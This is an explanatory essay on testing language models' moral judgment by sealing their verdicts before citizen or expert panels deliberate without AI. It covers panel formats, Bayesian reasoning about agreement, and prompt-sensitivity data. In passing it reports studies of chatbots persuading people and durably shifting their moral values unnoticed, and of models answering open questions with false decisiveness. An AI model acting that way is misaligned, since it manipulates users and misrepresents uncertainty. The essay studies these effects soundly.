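# Checking AI moral verdicts against panels that deliberate without AI

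## The problem and the basic design

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice to many people, and since about 2020 researchers have tried to measure how good their moral judgment is. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. This works well for arithmetic, but thoughtful people still disagree after long reflection about questions such as whether a doctor may override a patient's earlier refusal of treatment, so nobody has an answer key for them. One proposed solution is to compare the AI's answers with those of people who have reasoned carefully about the same cases without AI. The organisers of such a test record the AI's answers and seal them before a group of citizens or experts deliberates. They compare the two sets of conclusions only after the group has finished.

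In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues argue that current tests do not prove moral competence. In its account of the paper, the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of where the question matters in practice.

### Marking without an answer key

Most researchers have used an answer key anyway. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that 52 (75%) compare the model's judgments with a reference standard. The standard may come from crowd workers paid to label scenarios or from specialists. Snoswell and colleagues think this approach is mistaken for all but extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most moral problems that are at all complex, so a researcher who wants a single key must combine their judgments, and different methods of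 combining them give different keys.

An answer key that follows the majority on each point can even contradict itself. Suppose three people consider whether a landlord wronged a tenant by breaking a promise. Anna thinks he made the promise and that it still bound him, so he did wrong. Ben thinks he made it but that it had lapsed. Carla thinks such a promise would have bound him, but that he never made it. Ben and Carla therefore both think he did nothing wrong. The majority's answers are that he made the promise, that such a promise would bind him, and that he did nothing wrong.

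Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Only 10 of the 69 papers examine the acceptable range. The proposal is sensible, but somebody still has to say where the range ends, and a group that has deliberated without AI is one candidate.

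Expert-written marking schemes are another candidate. Lazar's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* discusses MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing each moral case. The best models satisfied roughly 60 to 70% of the weighted criteria. Lazar's group then had models write the criteria, and they scored as much as 89% by the benchmark's scoring method. When the group removed ambiguities from the human criteria, the models' original marks rose too. Lazar thinks today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. If that is even roughly right, we can no longer tell from a low mark whether the model or the marking scheme was at fault.

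### The credentials problem

In an older form of this problem, which philosophers call the credentials problem, someone who lacks moral expertise cannot easily tell who has it. A person who knows nothing about meteorology can still identify a good forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather that follows. Moral advice has no comparable independent check. To tell whether an adviser was right that a son should put his father in a care home, one has to judge the question oneself, and anyone who can do that reliably has little need of the adviser.

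Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, find the problem less serious. They argue that ordinary people have plenty of moral practice and can recognise a good argument. They add that people can consult several experts when experts disagree, and can look at how those who followed an adviser's advice have fared. They also think some AI systems could qualify as moral experts.

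Their reply works better for human advisers than for AI ones. Being able to recognise a good argument protects people less when the adviser is unusually good at arguing for anything, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that leading models now out-persuade prepared, paid expert debaters in live exchanges. Watching how advisees fare takes years and is little use for a policy that nobody has tried. The suggestion that works best for AI advisers is to consult a second expert, but this helps only if the second expert has not already heard the first one's opinion.

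### Agreement after the fact

Showing people the AI's answer and asking whether they agree would be a simpler check, but seeing the answer may cause them to agree. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people online whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, killing him, to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five. Each participant first read a piece of advice. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70% judged it right, compared with 27% when ChatGPT argued against it. About seven in ten readers sided with ChatGPT whichever answer it gave, so a test based on their agreement would have made both answers look successful.

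The AI's advice persuaded people even without an argument. When Krügel and colleagues removed the argument and kept only the recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different from those with the argument. They suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it.

The bridge is an extreme case, but the effect also appears in ordinary ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked people questions such as whether someone who has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 should keep the promise after learning that it would fetch $300 online. In one of their studies, 490 participants answered before and after reading a chatbot's advice, and their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of them had just seen the same chatbot give absurd advice on other problems, such as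 daily interpretive dance for idle teammates, but this made no detectable difference to how much their answers moved. In a further study, however, the advice seemed to be less persuasive when it came with obviously bad reasons, though good reasons made it no more persuasive than no reasons.

Waiting before polling people does not solve the problem either. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from total consequences. Two weeks later, when participants answered alone, each group still leaned further towards its chatbot's principles than it had at the start. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that shifts lasted about as long among 53 people in Hong Kong, some towards strictness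 and some towards leniency, depending on the chatbot's instructions. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the influence. This does not necessarily follow, since a person can notice pressure and still rate the speaker as unconvincing. But the lasting shift is enough to make any poll of people who have already heard the AI's view unreliable.

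### The five steps

The design therefore reverses the order. Its five steps are to choose the cases, seal the AI's verdicts, convene panels that work without AI, record the panels' conclusions, and then unseal the verdicts and compare them with those conclusions. A *panel* here means any group that meets to discuss a moral question and record a conclusion. A *verdict* is a stated answer to a moral question about a case, given as a word like "permissible" or a rating on a scale.

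In an invented example, a charity runs the only night ambulance on an island. A businessman offers to pay for a second ambulance for ten years, provided the charity never reveals that his factory polluted the island's wells thirty years ago. The wells are clean now, but the charity's director knows two families who still wonder why their children fell ill. May the charity take the money?

The organisers choose this case, among others, because people are likely to disagree about it and because it is a *new case*, meaning that neither it nor a close variant appears in the AI's training data. Novelty matters because a model given a famous dilemma may simply reproduce what philosophers have written about it. This is an instance of what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles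 the reasoning the answer presents.

Next the organisers put the case to the AI and record its answer before the panel meets. They keep this as a *sealed verdict*, which nobody can alter later and the panel cannot see. Suppose the AI answers "not permissible", with a rating of 3 on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 10 (clearly acceptable), and gives as its reason that the families' claim to the truth outweighs a benefit the charity could seek elsewhere. The organisers have to settle the exact wording of the question beforehand, because another phrasing might have produced another verdict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a warning from Haas and colleagues that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

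For the island case, the organisers then convene 24 citizens for three days. The panel is *unaided*, meaning that no AI input on the case reaches it by any route. Members may not consult chatbots on their own phones, and the people who write the briefing papers, appear as witnesses or lead the discussion may not use AI on the case either. With a larger budget, the organisers would run *parallel panels*, separate groups drawn and run in the same way that consider the same case without contact. Without them, nobody can tell how different the verdict of another 24 islanders might have been.

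On the last afternoon the members vote, and the organisers record the result before anyone opens the seal. Fifteen say the charity may not accept, eight say it may, and one abstains. Each member also writes a private rating, and the average is 3.8.

When the organisers open the envelope, the AI's verdict matches the majority's, and its rating is within a point of the average. Yet a third of the panel disagreed, and the AI's one-line verdict did not indicate that the question was so close. The value of the match also depends partly on how often the AI and the panel would have agreed anyway. But the AI's answer did not influence the panel's 15 votes, whereas ChatGPT's answer may have influenced the 70% who sided with it on the bridge dilemma.

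### Kinds of panel

Organisers can choose among several established formats. Most recruit by stratified lottery, a random draw adjusted so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The sizes and lengths given below are typical but vary in practice.

| Kind of panel | Who sits | How long | What members read and hear | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
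| Citizens' assembly | About 100 to 150 citizens from a stratified lottery | Several weekends | Learning materials; talks by experts, campaigners and people with a stake | Recommendations, by vote or consensus |
| Citizens' jury | About 12 to 25 citizens from a similar lottery | A few days | A shorter briefing; witnesses whom members question | A joint verdict or short report |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of several hundred | Usually a weekend | A balanced briefing with arguments for and against; experts' answers to the groups' questions | Individual answers to one questionnaire, before and after |
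| Expert panel | From a handful to a few dozen specialists | One meeting or several rounds | The case file and the research literature | A joint statement or individual scores |

The 24 islanders were a citizens' jury. A full assembly would represent the public better and give members more time to learn, but it would need several weekends per topic, so it could get through few cases. Expert panels are cheaper and quicker, but they bring back the credentials problem, because somebody has to pick the experts.

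The deliberative poll has the most explicit theory behind it. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it to show what the whole public would think about an issue if it could consider it under good conditions. Ordinary polls do not show this, because most people have little reason to study an issue when their own opinion has almost no influence. Fishkin draws a random sample of people, gives them the time and balanced information that the public lacks, and treats their later opinions as an estimate of the public's considered opinions.

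*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a large deliberation on American climate and energy policy. In 2021, a national sample of 962 people answered a questionnaire, read briefing materials with pros and cons for each proposal, talked in 104 small groups, heard balanced panels in plenary sessions and answered the questions again. A separate sample of 661 people answered essentially the same questionnaire at both times without deliberating, so the researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news. The deliberators' opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 issue questions. An AI that matched their first answers would often have failed to match their considered ones, which is a good reason to compare AI verdicts with a deliberating panel instead of an opinion poll.

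That poll would still not count as unaided, because an AI-assisted platform ran the small groups. It managed the speaking queue, nudged quiet members and stepped in over uncivil language. It left many decisions to the groups, such as when they had discussed a proposal enough, but a strict version of the test would need human moderators. Even then, the format would only estimate considered public opinion, as Fishkin intended, and that opinion can be wrong.

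The formats also differ in whether they produce a group decision. Members of assemblies and juries agree on a common text or vote, so the organisers get one conclusion for each case, perhaps with a count of dissenters. A deliberative poll doesn't require a group decision. The organisers collect answers from each participant separately, so they can see the spread of opinion and whose views changed during the discussion. DeliberationBench, a benchmark that compares chatbots' influence on opinion with that of deliberative polls, depends on these individual answers. Expert panels can work either way.

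Private ratings like those of the 24 islanders give a jury some of the same detail. They are worth collecting both before and after the discussion, because talking in a group can itself distort a conclusion. A deliberative poll of 300 people would have produced no joint verdict for the AI to match, only 300 ratings from before the discussion and 300 from after it. Before opening the envelope, the organisers would have had to decide whether the AI's 3 had to be close to the average to count as agreement, or only on the same side of the scale as most of the ratings.

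## What agreement and disagreement would show

In the island example, the AI and 15 of the 24 citizens concluded that the charity may not take the businessman's money. How much this agreement should raise confidence in the conclusion depends on how often the AI and the panel get such questions right, and on how often they are both wrong at once. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these rates.

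### The value of a match

Suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. In this invented example, the AI answers 80% of such questions correctly and the panel 70%, whether the right answer is yes or no. If the AI says yes, there is an 80% chance that yes is right.

Now the panel says yes as well. If yes is right, the chance that both say so is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If no is right, both have made a mistake, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The starting probability of 0.5 multiplies both figures and cancels out, so the probability that yes is right is

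0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06) ≈ 0.90

The panel's agreement has cut the risk that the AI is wrong from 20% to about 10%. If the panel had disagreed, the probability that the AI is right would have fallen from 80% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The AI's verdict would still have been more likely to be right than the panel's.

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 is valid only if the two judges have *conditional independence*, which means that once you know the right answer, learning one judge's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. Their verdicts can still be related. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two students who each answer five logic problems in six correctly. Even if they never meet, they will agree at least two-thirds of the time because both are good at logic. If their errors are independent, their agreement on an answer raises the probability that it is right from about 0.83 to about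 0.96. Conditional independence rules out only a tendency to succeed and fail on the same questions for some reason beyond each judge's general reliability.

### Errors from a common source

A *common source* is anything that shapes both verdicts, such as a well-known published argument, and so makes them agree whether or not they are right. Suppose that in half of all cases the AI and the panel both adopt the answer of such a source, which is right 80% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, as before. The chance that both are right is half of 0.80 plus half of 0.56, which is 0.68. The chance that both are wrong is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.06, which is 0.13. When the verdicts match, the probability that they are right is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.13), or about 0.84. If the AI and the panel always copy the source, that probability is 0.80, the same as for the AI's verdict alone.

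| How often both copy the source | How often they agree | Chance the AI is right when they agree | Chance the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 62% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| In half of cases | 81% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Always | 100% | 0.80 | They never disagree |

The more the AI and the panel have in common, the more often they agree, but the weaker each agreement is as evidence. An agreement rate of 81% would therefore seem like a better result than 62%, even though each match would show less. Disagreements become rarer but remain just as strong as evidence, because in this example the AI and the panel can disagree only when neither is copying.

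Sealing the verdict and isolating the panel stop the AI from influencing the panel, but they do not solve this problem, because two judges can make the same mistake without any contact. In Barnett's example, one woman judges a chick's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people judge it from its strut, and each method is right 90% of the time. Even if the millions discovered their method separately, their unanimous verdict is worth no more than the verdict of one of them, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted that they would agree. Barnett therefore measures dependence by how well one opinion would have allowed us to predict the other, beyond what the reliability of both would explain.

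A language model and a citizen panel inevitably draw on some of the same sources. The model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and then from people who rated its answers. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, even calls the ethics of current systems an extension of their designers' ethics. The citizens on the panel grew up with many of the same books, laws and news stories. A panel of educated Europeans in 1700 and a language model trained on the European books of that time would very probably have agreed that a wife owes her husband obedience, and sealing the model's verdict would not have exposed the mistake.

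The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose work Barnett discusses, points out that someone who borrows an opinion may check it first. *When experts disagree*, by Coady, also denies that dependent opinions are worthless as a general rule. Barnett agrees that checking matters, but only if it could have led to a different answer. Suppose the AI always repeats the common source, and the panel starts from the same source but catches half of its mistakes and never changes a right answer. Both are then right in 80% of cases and both wrong in 10%, so when they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, almost as high as the 0.90 for the fully independent panel. A panel whose members have heard the standard argument all their lives can still be a useful check if the organisers give them a serious chance to find any flaw in it, for instance by calling witnesses who reject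 the argument.

The size of the shared part is hard to estimate. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that even in the long debate over whether majorities among philosophers carry weight, neither side had worked out how much dependence reduces that weight. For language models, there is at least some evidence about how their reasons compare with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same 500 short moral scenarios and asked for a verdict and the grounds for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority verdict on 88 or 89% of the items, but the grounds matched much less well. For everyday wrongs, respondents could choose from ten principles, such as harm, promise-keeping and respect. The overlap between people's and models'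 choices averaged 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no principle in common) to 1 (the same selection).

Machidon and colleagues conclude that matching verdicts can be falsely reassuring, because a model that relies on different grounds may disagree with people in new cases. This is a fair worry about predicting the model's behaviour. But the human annotators' own choices of principles overlapped by only 0.42, so most of the mismatch isn't specific to models. Different grounds can also make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett shows that if two people have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes on the same question, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent judges. Whether people and models complement each other like this is unknown, partly because the grounds a model states may not be what produced its verdict. The three models' choices of principles overlapped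 by 0.69, so asking a second model would probably be a poor substitute for a panel.

### Larger panels

Adding members can make a panel more reliable. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, all are equally reliable, and their votes are independent, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows and eventually approaches certainty. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time under these conditions, the majority vote of a 25-member panel is right about 85% of the time, and that of a 101-member panel about 98%.

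Real votes are seldom independent. Even in a secret ballot, common causes can link the votes of people who never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several, including shared evidence, shared concepts and noise or heat in the room.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how shared evidence changes Condorcet's result. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Sometimes that evidence would mislead even an ideal reader, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If you know that a defendant is guilty and that ten jurors have voted to acquit, you should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because they have all seen the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its reliability approaches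 the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%.

Suppose that the briefing papers and the familiar arguments point to the right answer in 80% of moral cases, and that each panel member reads them correctly 60% of the time. A majority of 25 is then right about 71% of the time, close to the 70% assumed earlier. A majority of 101 is right about 79% of the time, and no panel, however large, can do better than 80%. If the AI relies on the same papers and arguments, its agreement with the panel cannot raise the probability of being right above 80% either, however well it reads them. Parallel panels with the same briefing would correct one another's misreadings but not errors in the briefing itself. Having separate teams write the briefings would help more, although the teams would still share a culture.

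Members can also be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who are right on most questions may still be wrong more often than right on certain kinds, such as those where the evidence is misleading. Agreement then counts against the answer. If the AI and the panel are each right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, and their errors are otherwise independent, the probability that they are right when they agree is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31. The duties of wives in 1700 may have been a question of this kind. The organisers can't easily tell whether they have picked another, and contested cases are likely to include some.

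### Moral convergence as evidence

Philosophers have debated a much larger version of the same inference. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that human values have become steadily more liberal over history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Michael Smith makes a similar argument in a 1994 passage quoted in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*. He thinks moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious.

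A dialogue in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) responds to Huemer by comparing moral convergence to the spread of neckties. Important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, although almost nobody once did. These countries did not arrive at ties independently, and nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct fashion. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) also rejects Huemer's explanation, arguing that the historical record fits better with the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths.

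The necktie reply shows that how people came to adopt a view matters more than how many have adopted it, not that liberal values are mistaken. Unlike historians, organisers of an AI test can record exactly what the panel read and heard during the test. But a language model's verdicts aren't independent of human moral views, because it is trained on human writing. Agreement between the AI and panels from several countries with different moral traditions would be more impressive than agreement with one panel, but less so if the model had already learned from each tradition's writings which answer its members would favour.

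### What "right" could mean

The calculations so far assume that there is a right answer but don't specify what makes it right. Philosophers disagree about that, and what a match between the AI and the panel shows depends on which view is correct.

Moral realists such as Huemer hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, the calculations apply as they stand, and a match is evidence about those facts, provided that the AI and the panel are both better than chance at finding them. A sceptic could argue, as Huemer's opponents do, that our moral beliefs come from emotions instilled by genes and culture, through processes with no tendency to identify objective facts. A sceptic who therefore gave the AI and the panel each a 50% chance of being right would learn nothing from a match, since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) is 0.5, the probability we started with. No result of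 the test could refute this sceptic, because the test does not measure the facts separately.

Constructivists instead hold that people in some way construct moral truth. On one version, the right answer is the one people would reach if they deliberated under ideal conditions, with full information, enough time and no pressure. A real panel is then an imperfect version of the process that determines the answer, and its reliability becomes easier to study. Organisers could give some panels three days and others ten days and more witnesses, then see how often the shorter deliberations reach the same conclusions as the longer ones. Shared culture is also less of a problem on this view. If ideal deliberators would start from their own society's values, an AI that has absorbed those values has learned part of what makes the answer right. Shared factual errors would still be a problem, as would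 prejudices that people would abandon after better deliberation.

Defining the right answer as whatever this panel decides would be a mistake, because the panel could then never be wrong and the AI would count as right whenever it predicted the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows constructed moral facts into jury theorems only if society has constructed them before the group decides.

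On the third view there are no moral facts, so there is no probability that an answer is right. The organisers can still ask whether a decision is legitimate, meaning that the people it affects have good reason to accept how it was made. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends deliberative polls as a standard on such procedural grounds. People who disagree about a policy can still agree that balanced information and discussion with opponents are a fair way to form an opinion about it. If the AI agrees with the poll, it has reached the same conclusion as a fair procedure. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't give the AI the procedure's legitimacy, just as predicting an election correctly doesn't give someone the right to appoint the winner.

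Lu also raises the possibility that a future AI might have its own ethical standpoint. If moral truth is relative to a standpoint, such an AI could disagree with the panel without either being mistaken. Lu argues that current language models have no such standpoint because they cannot work out for themselves which principles to follow. This argument relies partly on the fact that the models produce text by predicting the next word. That reliance is in tension with Lu's own rule that a system's capacities matter, not the process behind them. The possibility makes little practical difference to the test as people would run it today, because most organisers will want to know whether the AI is right by human standards.

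### Explaining a disagreement

Suppose the AI had answered "permissible" and the islanders had still voted 15 to 8 against. The AI may be wrong, perhaps because it assumed that the two families had already learned about the pollution. The panel may be wrong, perhaps because one angry and eloquent witness made the businessman's motives seem more important than they were. Or the question may have more than one defensible answer.

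The earlier calculation assumed that only one answer is defensible. Suppose instead that three possibilities are equally likely at the start: only yes is right, only no is right, or both are defensible. Suppose also that when both are defensible, the AI and the panel are each as likely to say yes as no. If both say yes, the probability that only yes is right is about 0.64, down from 0.90 in the earlier calculation, and the probability that both answers are defensible is 0.29. If they disagree, the probability that both answers are defensible rises only from 0.33 to 0.40. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence about which of the three explanations is correct.

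The organisers need to look at more than the AI's verdict and the panel's. If the AI changes its answer when somebody rewords the question without changing its meaning, the AI is more likely than the panel to be wrong. If well-briefed parallel panels all reject the AI's answer, that also counts against the AI, though the panels may share an error. If the panels disagree with each other, or each splits evenly after a careful discussion, the question may well be open.

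An AI's answer is often a poor guide to how open a question is. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people on dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. The models often agreed with the majority in clear cases but diverged sharply when the trade-off was contested. Where people expressed indecision, the models did not in more than 75% of responses. The study acknowledges that answers from many people will naturally vary more than repeated answers from one model. A single doctor might be just as decisive as the AI. But a decisive answer to an open question is misleading whoever gives it. The organisers could therefore ask the AI to seal, with its verdict, a second statement of how far it expects reasonable people to disagree.

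### If the AI's judgment is better than ours

Critics can object that the test would penalise the AI we should most like to have. If a panel is right 70% of the time, an AI that is always right would match it in 70% of cases, and every mismatch would be the panel's mistake. An AI that had no moral judgment but could perfectly predict the panel would match it every time.

The problem is milder if the AI and the panel make their errors independently. An AI that is right 80% of the time would match this panel in 62% of cases, one that is right 90% of the time in 66%, and the perfect one in 70%. Better judgment still leads to a higher score, but the differences are so small that organisers would need many cases to detect them.

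When an AI and a panel share a source, a worse AI can match the panel more often than a better one. In the earlier case, where both copy the source half the time, the panel is right in 75% of cases, so a perfect AI would match it in 75%. The AI that copies the same source is right only 80% of the time but would match the panel in 81% of cases, because it shares some of the panel's errors. Similarly, an AI in 1700 that defended wives' independence would have scored lower than one that did not. A developer who trained a model to maximise its matches would therefore reward it for learning the panel's prejudices as well as its wisdom.

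Some philosophers would go further and say that we should simply defer to an AI with better judgment. They reason that if an adviser reliably outperforms you, you do best to replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two will make you less accurate. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) rejects this for AI systems and argues that their answers should count as one reason among others. Lange says people should withhold or reconsider their deference when, for example, an equally reliable authority disagrees, they have evidence the AI probably did not consider, or the question falls outside the area where the AI has been validated.

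That last condition is the main difficulty for the objection, because the case for deferring rests on a track record, and nobody has one on contested moral questions. Anyone who attributes the AI's disagreement with the panel to the AI's better judgment has to show in some other way that its judgment is better. The objection does establish that disagreement alone doesn't prove that an AI is worse, so the organisers should not treat the match rate as a mark out of 100.

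They can instead inspect the disagreements one at a time. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) describes such a check on a simpler task, spotting moral language in posts. An independent expert reviewed selected posts in which AI models had found much more moral content than the human annotators had, and concluded that the AI was correct in most of them. Scoring the models against the annotators would have counted those correct answers as errors. But whether a post contains moral language is much easier to verify than whether a charity may accept hush money. The check also covered disagreements in only one direction, so it could not show how often the models missed moral language that people had noticed.

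When the AI and the panel disagree on a moral case, the inspectors should read both sets of reasons without knowing which came from the AI. They might find that the AI overlooked a promise in the case description, or that the panel misunderstood a medical fact. They should examine a random sample of the matches in the same way. If they look only at disagreements, they will miss every mistake that the AI and the panel share, and those mistakes inflate the match rate.

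If inspection finds no clear error on either side, the organisers can put the AI's reasons to a fresh panel. This panel has had help from the AI, so its verdict has to stay separate from the original comparison. But it can show whether people who reason carefully come to accept the AI's view once they have heard the case for it. The islanders, for example, might never have considered that the second ambulance would probably save several lives over ten years.

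Barnett considers how much weight to give a person who has been won over by someone else's argument. That weight depends on how likely the person was to accept a good argument and how likely to accept a bad one. Suppose the AI has said yes and the first panel no, leaving a probability of 0.63 that yes is correct, and that the AI has good arguments when it is right and bad ones when it is wrong. If good arguments win over 80% of fresh panels and bad ones 20%, winning over a fresh panel raises the probability to about 0.87. If bad arguments instead win over 70%, the probability rises only to about 0.66.

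In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, most participants sided with ChatGPT whichever way it argued, which is a reason to expect a result closer to the second figure. But those participants read the advice alone and online, and a panel with several days and hostile witnesses might be harder to mislead. The organisers can test this by having the AI write the strongest case it can for the opposite verdict and giving it to another fresh panel. If both fresh panels adopt the verdict they read a case for, neither panel's agreement is strong evidence that the AI is right. If only the case for the AI's original verdict still persuades its panel after discussion, the panel that deliberated without AI may well have missed something.

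This will not work if the AI is right for reasons that citizens cannot follow even after days of explanation. A fresh panel would then have to decide whether to trust the AI without being able to assess its argument, which is the credentials problem again.

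## Fixing the AI's verdict before the panel meets

Every comparison described so far needs a record of what the AI concluded before anyone knew the panel's result. Without one, organisers can bring the AI's verdict closer to the panel's in several ways, sometimes without intending to cheat.

### What sealing prevents

The easiest way to inflate the match rate is to pick the AI's answer after the panel has voted. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one may call the charity's bargain "not permissible" on Monday and "permissible" on Tuesday. An organiser who has both transcripts and knows that the islanders voted against the deal can publish Monday's without stating anything false. In the earlier example, an AI that is right 80% of the time matched an independent panel in 62% of cases. If the organisers could reverse a third of the mismatches by choosing another run or another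 wording, the match rate would rise to about 75%. The AI would then seem better than one that is always right, which would match that panel in only 70% of cases.

Even with a single transcript, a vague verdict lets the organisers decide after the panel votes whether the AI agreed with it. "The charity should proceed only with great care for the families", for example, fits either vote. The AI therefore has to choose from a few defined answers, and the definitions should specify, for instance, whether "permissible" means "not wrong" or "the best thing to do".

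The model may also change. Companies update and retire models, sometimes without changing the product name. Organisers who question the AI only after the panel has met may be testing a different system from the one they announced, perhaps one already exposed to news of the panel's decision.

Finally, the panel could learn the verdict if it isn't kept secret. Most participants in the trolley experiment adopted ChatGPT's answer, so even a moderator's hint could spoil the comparison. Ideally, nobody who meets the panel knows the verdict.

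### The model, the settings and the prompt

The file should identify the exact model version, the company or platform that ran it, the date, and every setting the organisers can control, including the temperature (how random the output is), the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and any standing instructions. The organisers should switch off web search and memory of earlier conversations, since either might lead the model to the panel's briefing papers. If the model is available to download, they can keep a copy for others to rerun years later. If it runs only on its developer's servers, the transcripts may be the only lasting record.

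Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, followed much of this procedure, but without a panel. They wrote 60 original medical ethics dilemmas and put each one to five models three times, at temperature 0, with a prompt they fixed beforehand. The prompt asked for a yes or no to a proposed action, a confidence rating from 0 to 1, and a reason. They did not infer a missing answer from the reason, and they counted a refusal as no response. The refusal rule proved useful when Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer one case in all three runs. In a study with a panel, an organiser who already knew the panel's vote could otherwise have counted that refusal as a "no".

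The prompt also has to set the order of the possible answers, which can influence the model's choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse and showed every pair in both orders to cancel this effect. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effect of printed order from the effects of the answer words and their labels, so it makes sense to vary all three independently. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, so the panel's questionnaire needs the same care.

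### How stable the verdicts are

A sealed verdict is of little use if the AI would give a different one when asked again. In the medical ethics audit, the models usually gave the same answer in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on every case it answered, GPT-5 on 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%. DeepSeek-R1's answers varied on nine of the 60 cases even at temperature 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness.

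The models agreed with one another less than with themselves. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time, and all five agreed on 32 of the 59 cases they all answered. An organiser who seals one model's verdict is therefore testing that model, and the result may not carry over to AI in general.

Mitsuyama and colleagues used only one prompt, so their figures don't show how rewording it would affect the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested rewording in a much larger study. They used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) had to either blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to decide. The researchers then changed either the story or how they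 asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 8.3% differed at least once |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A line meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

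Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of trivial edits as no larger than the models' ordinary inconsistency. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the 8.3% inconsistency rate counts any disagreement among three runs, and one extra run would differ from a model's usual answer less often. Still, the effect is small. Point of view matters far more. When the researchers retold the story in the third person without changing the conflict, 27.3% of verdicts changed.

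In one dilemma, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he had done wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A person might reasonably judge someone more harshly for sounding defensive, but an organiser writing up a case often chooses such phrases, usually without noticing.

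The effect of moving the instructions is harder to defend. Developers normally put standing instructions in the system prompt, and moving the same text there adds no information about the dilemma, yet it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. Across the three formats that required a definite verdict, about 35% of verdicts changed at least once. An organiser who picked the format after the panel had voted could therefore have chosen between verdicts in about a third of cases. Models that reason at length before answering did little better, changing 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

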